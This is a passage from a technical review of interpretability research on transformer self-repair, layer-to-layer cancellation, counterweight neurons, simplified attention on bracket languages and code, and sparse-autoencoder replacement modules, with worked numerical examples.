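Suppose the logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit then changes by $0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$, so a 2 percent change in scale offsets more than half of the lost direct effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization makes up for about 30 percent of a head's direct effect in many layers. However, they also describe this figure as a share of self-repair and advise against treating it as precise.

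Rescaling multiplies the difference between any two tokens' logits by the same factor, so it cannot restore lost information. If the head supplied the only evidence for Mary over John, the two names' logits stay equal.

Other self-repair comes from neurons that were already opposing the head. Suppose one component adds $x$ to a logit and a later one, in response, adds $-0.7x$, so that together they contribute $0.3x$. Removing the first component also removes the opposition to it, so the logit falls by $0.3x$ rather than $x$. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure and found that a few neurons often account for much of it. In Llama-7B, whose layers have 11,008 neurons each, the most active repairing neuron in the final layer offset at least 10 percent of one head's direct effect in over 40 percent of the cases they examined. But the neurons responsible varied from prompt to prompt. For a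 head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16 percent of the tokens. Many other neurons changed slightly in both directions, and these changes largely cancelled out.

Rushing and Nanda concluded from this variety that self-repair is unlikely to have a single explanation. They also discussed a more speculative idea, the iterative inference hypothesis, that the residual stream holds a draft prediction and each layer reduces its remaining error. In support, they added one GPT-2 Medium head's output to its own input, and the head's direct effect fell in proportion to the amount they added. However, induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, did not seem to undergo self-repair.

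### Neighbouring layers that partly reverse each other

An ablation can put a model into a state that no text would produce, so some self-repair may be a side effect of the intervention. Patrawala and colleagues first measured opposition between layers without changing the model. For each token, they computed the cosine similarity between the vectors that different layers add to the residual stream, then averaged it over about 100,000 tokens of WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles, and −1 for opposite vectors.

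In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), the outputs of neighbouring layers had an average similarity of about −0.2, and some pairs reached −0.4. The pattern was clearest in the first two-thirds of each network. The outputs of layers further apart were mostly at right angles or reinforced each other. A similarity of −0.2 means moderate opposition. If the two vectors are equally long, the second cancels a fifth of the first, and the rest of it points in other directions. This opposition is still well beyond chance, since the similarities averaged almost zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.03, when Patrawala and colleagues paired the outputs of neighbouring layers on different tokens.

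The opposition develops during pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Published intermediate versions of OLMo 7B show no consistent opposition after 5 percent of training. Some appears by 21 percent, and it then grows stronger and spreads to more layers. Architecture alone therefore does not produce the opposition, but it may prevent it. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models lack the pattern, and Patrawala and colleagues suggest that dropout, used in both, might be the reason, but they did not test this. Since GPT-2 does show self-repair, opposition between neighbouring layers cannot be its only source.

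How often layers oppose each other also depends on the text. In Llama 3.1 8B, an average of 12.4 pairs of neighbouring layers clearly opposed each other at a line break, but only 7.6 at the word "sustainability". The count rose by about one for every thousand tokens of preceding text. Numbers, dates and punctuation had high counts, perhaps because their meaning depends more on context. An average measured on one kind of text may therefore not apply to another.

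These correlations could arise because both layers respond to something earlier in the network. To test for a direct link, Patrawala and colleagues multiplied one layer's contribution by factors from 0 to 2 before the next layer received it. The next layer opposed a larger contribution more and a smaller one less, and the similarity changed almost linearly. When they removed the contribution entirely, the similarity became positive in some layers, mostly early ones, so the next layer added back a little of what was missing. The correction began to weaken at two to three times the normal size (the paper gives both figures), which may be one reason steering a model requires strong amplification.

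The next layer can shrink some parts of the contribution and preserve or enlarge others. A small change $\Delta$ in a layer's input changes its output by about $J\Delta$, where the Jacobian $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the input. The layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the change in the stream becomes about $\Delta + J\Delta$. If $J\Delta = \lambda\Delta$ for some number $\lambda$, called an eigenvalue, the new change is about $(1+\lambda)\Delta$. The layer therefore removes the change at $\lambda = -1$, leaves it the same at $\lambda = 0$ and enlarges it by half at $\lambda = 0.5$.

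Patrawala and colleagues computed the eigenvalues of the symmetric part of the Jacobian, $(J + J^\top)/2$, and selected the 50 directions that contained the largest shares of the previous layer's contribution, just over 15 percent of it in total. In 50 cases where neighbouring layers opposed each other, the eigenvalues clustered around −1 and around 0.5, so the later layer reversed some parts of the contribution and reinforced others. In 50 cases without opposition, the eigenvalues clustered around 0.

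An eigenvalue of −1 would be very useful if it meant that the next layer erased any error along that direction. However, the symmetric part describes only the response along the direction of the change, and the layer may also add something at right angles. Take

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 2 \\ -2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its symmetric part has only the eigenvalue −1, yet the layer turns an error of $(1, 0)$ into $(0, -2)$, replacing the original error with a new one twice as long. So the eigenvalues can show reversal even when the total error grows.

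Patrawala and colleagues propose that layers oppose each other because one layer writes several candidate features and the next, after gathering more context, removes the ones that do not fit. At the token "202" in "1,808,202", one layer might write features for hundreds, thousands and millions, and the next might remove the wrong ones. They call this "propose and reject" and say they did not test it. If they are right, the later layer removes specific kinds of content, so there is no reason to expect it to remove an arbitrary rounding error equally well.

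### Counterweights and the size of the dose

A layer's total output can hide units that respond in opposite ways. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) measured individual units and varied the upstream signal in steps. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether factual statements were true or false. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact it asserted, and analyzed only the pairs that the model judged correctly. In each model, one or two MLP neurons, which they call the core, carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict.

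Suppose a core neuron has an activation of $a$ on one statement and $a'$ on its partner. If somebody sets it to a value $v$ while the model reads the first statement, the dose is

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}, \qquad m = \frac{a + a'}{2}$$

The dose is 1 in the normal model, 0 at the midpoint, where the neuron no longer distinguishes true from false, and −1 when the neuron takes the value it has on the other statement in the pair. For example, if the activation is 4 on the true statement and −2 on the false one, deleting it by setting it to zero gives a dose of $-1/3$, which pushes the model slightly towards the wrong answer. With other activations, the same deletion would give a different dose. Replacing an activation with its average has the same problem for individual prompts. When Ahmad and colleagues did this to two heads of GPT-2 Small, the dose fell outside the range from −1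 to 1 on 8 percent of the prompt pairs for one head and 40 percent for the other.

At each dose, they measured how much a downstream unit contributed to the correct verdict. To do so, they gave the unit the activation it would have on the partner statement, with the partner's core at the corresponding dose, and recorded how far the correct answer's lead in logits fell. For a unit $r$, the contribution followed approximately a straight line:

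$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

The constant $\text{own}_r$ is the part of the unit's contribution that does not depend on the core, and the slope $\gamma_r$ measures how the unit responds to the core. A unit with a negative slope is a counterweight, because its contribution rises when the core's signal weakens. A unit with a positive slope is a relay, because it passes the signal on. One counterweight in layer 31 of Mistral has a constant of about −0.39 and a slope of about −0.40. Its predicted contribution is −0.79 in the normal model, −0.39 at the midpoint and almost zero when the core takes its partner's value. The neuron therefore opposes the correct verdict in the normal model, and this opposition gradually disappears as the core weakens. A backup that switched on only after a failure would stay at its normal level until the core's signal crossed some threshold,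 and then jump.

| Model | Downstream units tested | Counterweights | Relays | $R^2$ on new doses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 20 | 18 | 0 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22 | 14 | 3 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16 | 9 | 5 | 0.90 |
| Mistral-7B | 23 | 11 | 8 | 0.65 |
| Total | 81 | 52 | 16 | |

Ahmad and colleagues report that 68 of the 81 units follow the law. They tested only whether each slope differed from zero, so the result shows that 68 units respond to the core but not that each response is linear. They also selected units whose weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsehood, which affects the ratio of counterweights to relays.

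To test the straight-line relationship, Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then used it to predict the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5. The predictions explained between 65 and 91 percent of the variance ($R^2$ in the table). Because the new doses lie between the fitted ones, this shows that the response is smooth, but other smooth curves could fit as well, and a quadratic fitted better. Adding the quadratic term hardly changed the slopes. Beyond a dose of −1 the response levelled off, and only ten of the 68 units stayed on their lines. No experiment used a dose above 1, so the law is untested for core signals stronger than normal.

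To check that the result didn't depend on their choice of task and units, Ahmad and colleagues returned to the sentences about Mary and John. They weakened two name movers in GPT-2 Small and measured the ten later-layer heads that Wang and colleagues and others had already described. Seven followed the law, and all seven were counterweights, including heads known as backup name movers. The strongest counterweight by far was a head that earlier research had found to suppress whatever token the model is about to predict.

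Two of the other three heads barely responded. The third had a curved response because it received much of the core's signal through the strongest counterweight. When Ahmad and colleagues controlled that counterweight along with the core, the third head's response became linear and its slope nearly quadrupled. How much one counterweight compensates can therefore depend on another.

Some evidence suggests that the slopes are properties of the network and not just of the test sentences. In each of the four larger models, units whose input weights aligned more closely with the core's output weights tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82. Measuring this alignment requires no text, but it predicts only the relative size of a slope, not whether a unit is a counterweight or a relay.

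The compensation was only partial. In the three models for which Ahmad and colleagues give a figure, the responding units restored 6 to 11 percent of the verdict that the intervention removed. In versions of the same models without instruction training, they restored 11 to 27 percent. The figures depend on the method of calculation. In a separate calculation, a single Gemma neuron accounted for 17 percent on true statements and 25 percent on false ones.

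### One mechanism or several

Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair has a single explanation, while Rushing and Nanda thought this unlikely, but their accounts overlap. A neuron that performs anti-erasure opposes a head in the normal model and opposes it less after an ablation, so it is also a counterweight. The dose scale may also explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda saw, since the same ablation delivers a different dose on every prompt.

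Still, the newer study doesn't show that the noise would disappear at a controlled dose. Its lines describe averages over hundreds of similar prompts, whereas Rushing and Nanda found the variation between individual tokens of general text, where different neurons took part on different prompts. Individual responses can be very irregular even when their average is simple. The newer study also used only one verdict task and one sentence pattern, which is a narrow basis for a general law.

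The two papers also seem to disagree about normalization. Ahmad and colleagues calculate that it explains at most 4.5 percent of the change in a unit's contribution, while Rushing and Nanda give a rough figure of 30 percent. The smaller number comes from three neurons in three models, with 50 pairs of statements each. Ahmad and colleagues' main argument is convincing for those neurons. Their contributions changed from opposing the verdict to supporting it, and normalization can't reverse the sign of a contribution because it multiplies it by a positive factor.

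But the two numbers come from different interventions. Ahmad and colleagues swapped one activation for another, which does not necessarily reduce the norm of the residual stream. Rushing and Nanda replaced a head's output with output from unrelated text, which usually did reduce it. Ahmad and colleagues say that their result does not carry over to deletions. Normalization therefore remains a second source of self-repair when a component's contribution disappears, as when someone prunes a head or removes a layer.

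### Consequences for simplified models

None of these studies compressed a model, so their implications for compression are inferred. If compression weakens an upstream signal, the downstream components that oppose it should do so less strongly, offsetting part of the loss without retraining or calibration data. Because these components respond to the signal itself, this compensation should depend less on the particular text than a fitted correction does.

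The inference is strongest for a moderate weakening of a signal that the network already opposes. Rounding errors can point in many other directions. For those, Chen and colleagues' finding that new errors tend to oppose inherited ones is more direct evidence. Relays do not help, because they pass the weakening on.

Even a perfectly linear counterweight offers less protection than the term "self-repair" suggests. Suppose an upstream module adds a signal $s$ to the output and a counterweight adds $-0.4s$, so together they add $0.6s$. If a simplification weakens the signal by 10 percent, the output falls by $0.06s$, compared with $0.1s$ without the counterweight, but this is still 10 percent of what the two modules contribute together. The reduction helps mainly when other parts of the network support the same answer, because the error is then small compared with the total output.

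The inference also assumes that compression leaves the counterweight intact, but it usually changes the downstream layers too. Suppose simplification weakens the upstream signal to $0.6s$ and pruning removes the counterweight. The output is still $0.6s$, as in the original model, although both modules are now wrong. Restoring only the upstream module raises the output to $s$, and restoring only the counterweight lowers it to $0.36s$. On any text where the upstream simplification leaves the signal at full strength, the output is $s$ even if neither module is restored.

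## Small transformers with controlled shifts: agreement on familiar inputs, divergence on new ones

Friedman and colleagues ran an early systematic test of how simplified models behave on new inputs. They trained small transformers on data whose structure they controlled, simplified one part of each model, and compared the result with the original on familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The two models usually agreed on familiar inputs and diverged more on new ones. In most cases the simplified model did worse than the original, but in one setting it did better.

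### A language made of brackets

Friedman and colleagues' main task used Dyck languages, which consist of strings of balanced brackets. Each opening bracket is closed later by one of the same type, and pairs may nest but not cross, so `([])` is allowed and `([)]` is not. The nesting depth at any point is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. They used 20 bracket types and a maximum depth of 10, and trained on 200,000 strings. To predict a closing bracket, a model has to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket. They scored only closing brackets at least ten positions after their matching opening bracket.

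The test sets depend on a string's structure, which is its pattern of opening and closing brackets regardless of type. For example, `([])[]` and `{<>}()` have the same structure. Each test set contained 20,000 strings that did not occur in training.

| Test set | What is new | Accuracy of the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar structures | Only the choice of bracket types | Perfect |
| New structures, up to 32 tokens | The pattern of opening and closing | Nearly perfect |
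| New structures, over 32 tokens | The same, in longer strings | Nearly perfect |
| Greater depth | Nesting up to depth 20 | About 75 percent |

The model had two layers with one attention head each. Its first layer appeared to work out the depth at each position, and its second used the depth to find the matching bracket. Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer's attention. For each position, an attention head computes a query vector $q$ and compares it with a key vector $k_j$ for every position $j$ that it can see. The share of attention that position $j$ receives is

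$$a_j = \frac{e^{q \cdot k_j}}{\sum_m e^{q \cdot k_m}}$$

They collected the keys and queries from 1,000 training strings and simplified them in two ways. One kept only the highest-ranked directions of a singular value decomposition, and the other replaced each vector with the centre of the nearest cluster. A third simplification, one-hot attention, gave all the attention to the highest-scoring position and needed no data. They left the rest of the network unchanged, without refitting later modules to the simplified attention.

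### Where the simplified model fails

When Friedman and colleagues reduced the keys and queries from 32 dimensions to four, the simplified model still made almost all the same predictions as the original on familiar structures. On new structures, the original remained nearly perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. Clustering produced a similar gap. Judging the original by its simplified version would therefore underestimate how well the original generalizes.

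The discarded directions helped to distinguish one depth from another. The most prominent directions in the keys and queries captured only approximate depth and whether it was odd or even. On short strings with new structures, the simplified head usually attended to a position an even number of places away from the right one. It still distinguished odd depths from even ones but had lost some of the distinction between depths such as 1 and 3.

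A constructed example shows that the same simplification can be harmless on one string and cause an error on another. Suppose keys and queries have two coordinates, with the value (3, 1) at depth 1, (−3, 1) at depth 2, (3, −1) at depth 3 and (−3, −1) at depth 4. The first coordinate separates odd from even depths and, if all four depths are equally common, accounts for 90 percent of the total squared length. Simplifying to one dimension would keep only this coordinate. Suppose also that the head can attend only to opening brackets, and that each bracket's attention score gets a bonus of 0.1 times its position, which favors recent brackets.

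After `([{}]`, the depth is 1 and the next closing bracket should be `)`. The query is (3, 1), which gives these scores:

| Opening bracket | Depth | Original score | Original attention | Simplified score | Simplified attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(` | 1 | 10.1 | 86% | 9.1 | 45% |
| `[` | 2 | −7.8 | 0% | −8.8 | 0% |
| `{` | 3 | 8.3 | 14% | 9.3 | 55% |

The original head attends mainly to `(` and the simplified head mainly to `{`, so the simplified model would probably predict the wrong bracket. The shorter string `([]` has only depths 1 and 2, and dropping the second coordinate lowers both scores by exactly 1. Subtracting the same number from every score leaves the attention unchanged, so the simplification causes no error on this string for a later layer to offset.

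The simplified models also failed at greater depths; the eight-dimensional one did badly at depths 11 and 12, where the original often still succeeded. When the original chose the wrong bracket, the simplified head made similar mistakes at shallow depths but different ones beyond depth 10. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the original may represent deeper levels along additional directions, which the decomposition discards because the model never uses them on the training strings.

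### Where the simplified model does better

One-hot attention closely matched the original on every test set except the one with greater depth, where it was slightly more accurate than the original. The improvement was largest at high depths and in cases where the original gave its highest score to the correct bracket. The simplification therefore led to an overestimate of how well the original generalizes to greater depth.

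The original model made mistakes in these cases because it spread its attention over other brackets. If the correct bracket scores 10 and one other bracket scores 8, the correct one receives 88 percent of the attention. If ten other brackets score 8, the correct one still has the highest score, but its share falls to 42 percent. One-hot attention gives it 100 percent in both cases.

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that some dilution of this kind is unavoidable. If the highest and lowest scores differ by $\delta$, no item among $n$ can receive more than $e^{\delta}/n$ of the attention. In a transformer with a fixed vocabulary, $\delta$ has an upper limit, so the largest possible share shrinks towards zero as the input grows. They measured an average $\delta$ of about 5.7 in the language model Gemma 2B on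 a piece of code about 4,000 tokens long. A head with that value could give any one token at most about 7 percent of its attention. The same effect could explain why one-hot attention helps on bracket languages, which they did not study. They also warn that one-hot attention can make a trained model less accurate, because the wrong item may have the highest score on larger inputs.

### Computer code and other tasks

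Friedman and colleagues repeated the test with four-layer transformers that predict the next character of a computer program. They trained the models on about 200,000 Java functions with brackets nested at most three deep. The test sets contained new Java functions of the same kind, more deeply nested Java functions, and functions in JavaScript, PHP and Go. They simplified one attention head at a time and counted how often the simplified model kept the original's correct predictions.

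Agreement was consistently lower in the unfamiliar languages. The gap was small for spaces and Java keywords, which can often be predicted from nearby characters, and larger for closing brackets and names that had already appeared in the function. One attention head mattered far more than the others for repeated names. After it was reduced from 64 dimensions to 16, the model kept 75 percent of its correct predictions in Java but only 61 percent in the unfamiliar language where it did worst. The head seemed to be an induction head, the type for which Rushing and Nanda found little self-repair.

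Deeper nesting in Java produced no clear gap over all characters. Friedman and colleagues suspected that the surrounding code in real programs indicates the bracket type, so the model needn't rely on depth. When they looked only at closing brackets, agreement was lower at greater depths, and the gap grew somewhat when they reassigned bracket types and increased the number of types. This supports their explanation, since a redundant cue can hide the loss of a feature until the cue is removed.

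The gap does not appear under every shift. In SCAN, a synthetic task, a model translates instructions such as "turn thrice" into sequences of commands. One test combined the verb "jump", which the model had seen only on its own, with familiar instructions. The original model was about 99 percent accurate, and simplifying its heads caused no clear gap. Other researchers have found that models that pass this test represent "jump" much like other verbs, so directions fitted to the training data would also cover the new combinations. A small but consistent gap did appear on instructions longer than any in training, where the original model was only about 60 percent accurate.

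### Lost information or a failed offset

A gap like this can arise in two ways. The simplification may discard information that matters little on familiar inputs but more on new ones, and no later layer compensates for the loss. Alternatively, it may cause a large error on all inputs, which a later module offsets only on the familiar ones. Only the second case is fragile cancellation. In the earlier two-feature example, the uncompensated error is $x_2$, so if $x_2$ varies little on familiar data and a lot on new data, the simplified model will seem to generalize badly even though nothing offset its error on the familiar data.

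Most of the evidence from Friedman and colleagues points to lost information. They compared the simplified model's predictions and attention patterns with the original's, measuring the difference in attention with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical patterns. Both the predictions and the patterns were closer to the original on familiar structures than on new ones. If a later module had been masking a large error on familiar strings, the attention patterns should have differed there while the predictions agreed.

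The design also left little room for cancellation. Friedman and colleagues simplified only one component at a time, so errors from two simplifications could not offset each other. In the bracket model, only the second layer's MLP and the conversion of the result into predictions came late enough to respond to a simplification. The code models had more layers above most of the simplified heads, so compensation is more plausible there. Friedman and colleagues say that simplifying a whole circuit at once might cause larger gaps.

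They also found the gap on new structures without a distribution shift. When they drew fresh strings from the training distribution, the results nearly matched those for long strings with new structures. Almost all the fresh strings had new structures too, because the number of possible structures grows very quickly with length, from 16,796 for 20 brackets to about 6.6 billion for 40 if depth is unlimited. The simplification therefore failed on the same kind of data they had fitted it to. It looked accurate on familiar structures partly because those strings were short, with at most 30 tokens. Only the set with greater depth tests a real distribution shift.

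Singular value decomposition ranks directions by size, not by use, so it can discard information that the model needs. In an experiment described in *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a small network learned to report two features of its input, one a simple linear function and the other highly nonlinear. It reported both perfectly on new data, but the simple feature accounted for over 50 percent of the variance in the network's last internal layer and the complex one for about 5 percent. A simplification that kept 90 percent of the variance could therefore remove most of what the network needs for one of its two tasks. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), which first reported the experiment, traces part of the imbalance to the order of learning. The difference was smaller when the network learned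 the complex feature first.

Determining which explanation is right requires measuring the error inside the network. In the bracket model, let $\Delta a$ be the change in what the simplified attention adds to the residual stream, and $\Delta m$ the resulting change in what the MLP adds. If information is lost, $\Delta a$ should be small on familiar strings and large on new ones. If the MLP offsets the error on familiar strings but not on new ones, $\Delta a$ should be large on both, and $\Delta m$ should point against it only on the familiar ones. Friedman and colleagues don't report these quantities. Agreement between predictions is not a substitute, because a moderate error may leave the predicted bracket unchanged if the correct one scored far above the alternatives.

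*Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) keeps a small network and its simplified explanation fixed while gradually rotating and stretching the distribution of inputs. It reports that the explanation covers mainly the directions active on the original data and becomes less accurate as the data move away from them. This is again consistent with lost information. The explanation is a trained replacement module, a type of simplification that has other problems too.

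### Predicting behaviour from attention patterns

If familiar data can hide what a model needs elsewhere, it would be useful to predict its behaviour on new inputs from its internals. Li, Wattenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tried this with 270 small transformers trained to accept or reject strings of round brackets. The training strings were either properly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a model could succeed by checking the nesting or just by counting. The test strings, such as `())(`, had equal numbers but were not properly nested, so a model that counts accepts them and a model that checks nesting rejects them.

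All the models were at least 99 percent accurate on familiar strings, but their results on the test strings varied widely. Sixty-six accepted every test string, as a counting rule would. Twenty-eight rejected at least 90 percent of them, including three that rejected them all. The models differed in number of layers, number of attention heads, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and random seed. None of the single-layer models learned to check nesting.

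Twelve of the single-layer models accepted a test string if its first bracket was an opening one and rejected it otherwise. On familiar data this rule would misjudge half of the strings that should be rejected, so the models evidently did not follow it there. Li and colleagues suggest that the rule is left over from early training, and that the rest of the model learned to suppress it on familiar strings but not on others. The rule survived only in models trained without weight decay, and other single-layer models seemed to pass through it during training, which supports this explanation. If they are right, these models contain an offset that fails on new inputs, and it arose without any simplification. However, they inferred the suppression from the models' answers and did not measure it.

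Li and colleagues tried to predict which rule a model would follow from where its heads attended at the end of a string. A string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets is properly nested only if its depth never falls below zero. Some heads attended clearly more, or clearly less, to positions with negative depth than to other positions. Models with a head that did this on familiar strings were more likely to follow the nesting rule on the test strings. The link held among models with the same number of layers and weight decay, wherever such models varied enough to test it.

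Of the heads that tracked depth on familiar strings, 23 percent stopped doing so on the test strings. To find out whether the attention patterns caused the behaviour, Li and colleagues made every head attend equally to all positions available to it. This made some models less likely to check nesting, but it had the opposite effect in many models that had heads whose preference depended on the final depth. The presence of these heads still predicted that a model would check nesting, even though their attention on the test strings worked against it. This finding applies when heads are classified by their behaviour on the test strings. When Li and colleagues classified them by their behaviour on familiar strings, removing the patterns tended to make models less likely to check nesting for both types of head.

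Flattening the attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.5 percent on average but often changed behaviour on the new test strings considerably. The two effects were only weakly correlated, at 0.24. Li and colleagues propose that backup circuits compensate for the loss on familiar strings and become unreliable on new ones. That would be error cancellation that fails on new inputs, but they did not look for the backup circuits directly. A simpler possibility is that a model with flattened attention can still tell whether the numbers of opening and closing brackets match. Equal attention computes an average over the string, and if each opening bracket contributes +1 and each closing bracket −1, the average is zero exactly when the numbers match. This is all a model needs to classify the familiar strings, so it would keep its accuracy on them without any backup. Distinguishing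 the two explanations would require checking whether other components change their output when the attention is flattened.

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion about causal evidence in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They predicted whether individual answers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct would be correct after changes such as typing errors, new wording or another language. Their best method takes the internal variable that should determine the answer, copies its value from the new prompt into familiar prompts, and checks whether the model's answers change as expected. It gave the best predictions in eight of ten tests. These results are compatible with those of Li and colleagues, who predicted which rule a whole model would follow rather than whether one answer would be right.

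Huang and colleagues tested this causal method on sentences like the earlier one about Mary and John, and compared it with a classifier trained on the model's internal vector at the last token of the prompt. They scored each method by how often it ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one, so guessing would score 0.5. On familiar sentences, the classifier scored 0.82 and the causal method 0.999. When the names came from another language, the classifier fell to 0.61 and the causal method stayed at 0.997. On reworded sentences, the classifier fell to 0.44, slightly worse than guessing.

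## Interpretable replacements for layers: matching outputs by a different route

Friedman and colleagues simplified attention heads by singular value decomposition or clustering, neither of which takes the model's output into account. Other interpretability researchers train a replacement for part of the model. Training can find a replacement that matches the original on the training text but computes its answer differently. In some cases, later layers cancel an error that the replacement introduces, while in others the replacement uses another mechanism and no errors cancel.

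### What the replacement modules reproduce

In the sparse autoencoders that Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) used in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, the feature strengths $f$ and the reconstruction $\hat{h}$ of an internal vector $h$ are

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = D^\top f + b_d$$

Each row of the dictionary $D$ is the direction of one feature. The vectors of GPT-2 Small have 768 numbers, and the dictionary started with 46,080 features. Standard training minimises

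$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \phi\,\|f\|_1$$

where the second term penalises the sum of the feature strengths and so keeps most of them at zero.

A transcoder uses the same kind of features to predict an MLP's output from its input. In a cross-layer transcoder, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe in *Circuit Tracing*, a feature can contribute to the predicted MLP output of its own layer and of every later layer. The prediction for layer $\ell$ is therefore a sum over features from all layers up to that one:

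$$\hat{y}^{(\ell)} = \sum_{j \le \ell} W^{j \to \ell} f^{(j)}$$

| Module | Takes in | Reproduces | Training loss, besides the sparsity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | A vector inside the model | The same vector | Squared error of the vector |
| End-to-end sparse autoencoder | A vector inside the model | The model's next-token probabilities | Difference between the two sets of probabilities |
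| Transcoder | The input of one MLP | The output of that MLP | Squared error of the output |
| Cross-layer transcoder | The residual stream at every layer | The outputs of all MLPs | Squared error, summed over layers |

The end-to-end version uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure the difference between the two sets of probabilities. The divergence is zero when they are identical. During training, the autoencoder's output passes through the rest of the model, whose weights stay fixed. Braun and colleagues proposed this version because an ordinary autoencoder may use many of its features to represent content that hardly affects the model's predictions.

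### Why the right output is not enough

A loss on the output alone doesn't depend on how later layers produce that output. Suppose the original model produces the vector $(x, 0, z)$ at some layer. One later unit passes on the first coordinate. Another doubles the second coordinate and clips the result to $[-2, 2]$. The model uses this second unit only for other kinds of text. No later unit uses the third coordinate. The output is the sum of the two units, which is $x$.

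An autoencoder could leave the output unchanged by dropping $z$. It could also move $x$ to the second coordinate at half its size, so that the other unit restores it. The table compares the two for $z = 3$.

| Vector | Squared error of the vector at $x = 1$ | Contributions of the two units at $x = 1$ | Output at $x = 1$ | Output at $x = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, $(x, 0, z)$ | 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 | 4 |
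| $z$ dropped, $(x, 0, 0)$ | 9 | 1 and 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Detour, $(0, x/2, z)$ | 1.25 | 0 and 1 | 1 | 2 |

In the detour, the errors cancel because one unit contributes 1 too little and the other contributes 1 too much. If $x$ never exceeds 2 in the training text, the output loss is zero, but the errors no longer cancel at $x = 4$. Dropping $z$ causes no error in either unit, so nothing needs to cancel, yet it produces the larger reconstruction error. We therefore can't distinguish the two cases by the size of this error.

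### Three ways to train an autoencoder

Braun and colleagues were concerned about such detours. An autoencoder trained only on outputs might exploit a transformation in a later layer that the original model doesn't use, or uses for another purpose. They therefore trained a further version with an added loss on the residual stream after the autoencoder:

$$\text{KL} + \phi\,\|f\|_1 + \frac{\beta}{L - \ell}\sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L-1} \|\hat{h}^{(k)} - h^{(k)}\|^2$$

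Here $\ell$ is the layer with the autoencoder, $L$ is the number of layers, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the added term. They chose one autoencoder from each of the three training methods, all for layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, so that the three affected the output about equally.

| Training | Active features per token | Rise in output loss | Length of the reconstructed vector, relative to the original |
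|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction only (local) | 69.4 | 0.144 | 0.92 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 0.145 | 0.31 |
| End-to-end with the added loss | 36.8 | 0.124 | 0.56 |

The original model's output loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, was 3.139, so a rise of 0.144 increases perplexity from about 23.1 to 26.7. The local and purely end-to-end autoencoders had nearly the same output loss, but the end-to-end one had much larger reconstruction errors at every later layer. With the added loss, these errors were almost the same as the local autoencoder's. Layers 2 and 10 showed the same pattern.

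The purely end-to-end method was also unstable. When Braun and colleagues repeated it with another random seed, it found quite different features, while the other two methods found similar ones each time. Many sets of features can apparently produce the same outputs through different activations, so we may learn little about the original computation from the set that training finds.

Part of the error came from shrinkage. GPT-2 rescales the residual stream before each layer, so a vector with the right direction but only 31 percent of its normal length gives the next layer the same input as a full-length one. However, that layer's output is then about three times as large relative to the stream. Braun and colleagues rescaled the vectors before comparing them, which greatly reduced the errors of both end-to-end versions but left the overall pattern similar.

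Some of the remaining error may be harmless, like the loss of $z$ in the example. At layer 10, the autoencoder with the added loss reproduced one prominent direction poorly at every position except the first. Braun and colleagues found that this direction had little functional importance. Their measurements therefore show that the activations took a different path through the model, but not how much of the difference later layers had to cancel.

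The added loss discourages detours because an error in the residual stream stays there until a later layer removes it. But the sum starts one layer after the autoencoder, so if the next layer completely removed the autoencoder's error, the added loss would be zero, even if that layer wouldn't do the same on other text.

At layer 6, the autoencoder with the added loss had a larger error than the local one, but in later layers the two errors were nearly equal. Later layers may have cancelled part of the extra error, or the errors that arose there may have been large enough in both cases to hide the initial difference. To find out which, one would have to measure the direction of each layer's response as well as the size of the total error.

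The loss also averages over web text, and Braun and colleagues evaluated the autoencoders on other samples from the same collection. A close match on those samples doesn't guarantee one on unfamiliar text or after an edit. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) later trained first on reconstruction and then briefly on reconstruction and output together, with mixed effects on measures of interpretability.

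### Fitting later layers to the replacement

In Braun's experiments, only the autoencoder changed. Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, instead kept a finished autoencoder fixed and trained low-rank changes to the model's weights so that its output with the autoencoder inserted matched its original output.

For one set of autoencoders, training only the layers after each autoencoder to compensate for its errors removed between 30 and 55 percent of the increase in loss it had caused, measured on held-out text. The training used 15 million tokens. Changing only the layer immediately after the autoencoder gave much of the benefit.

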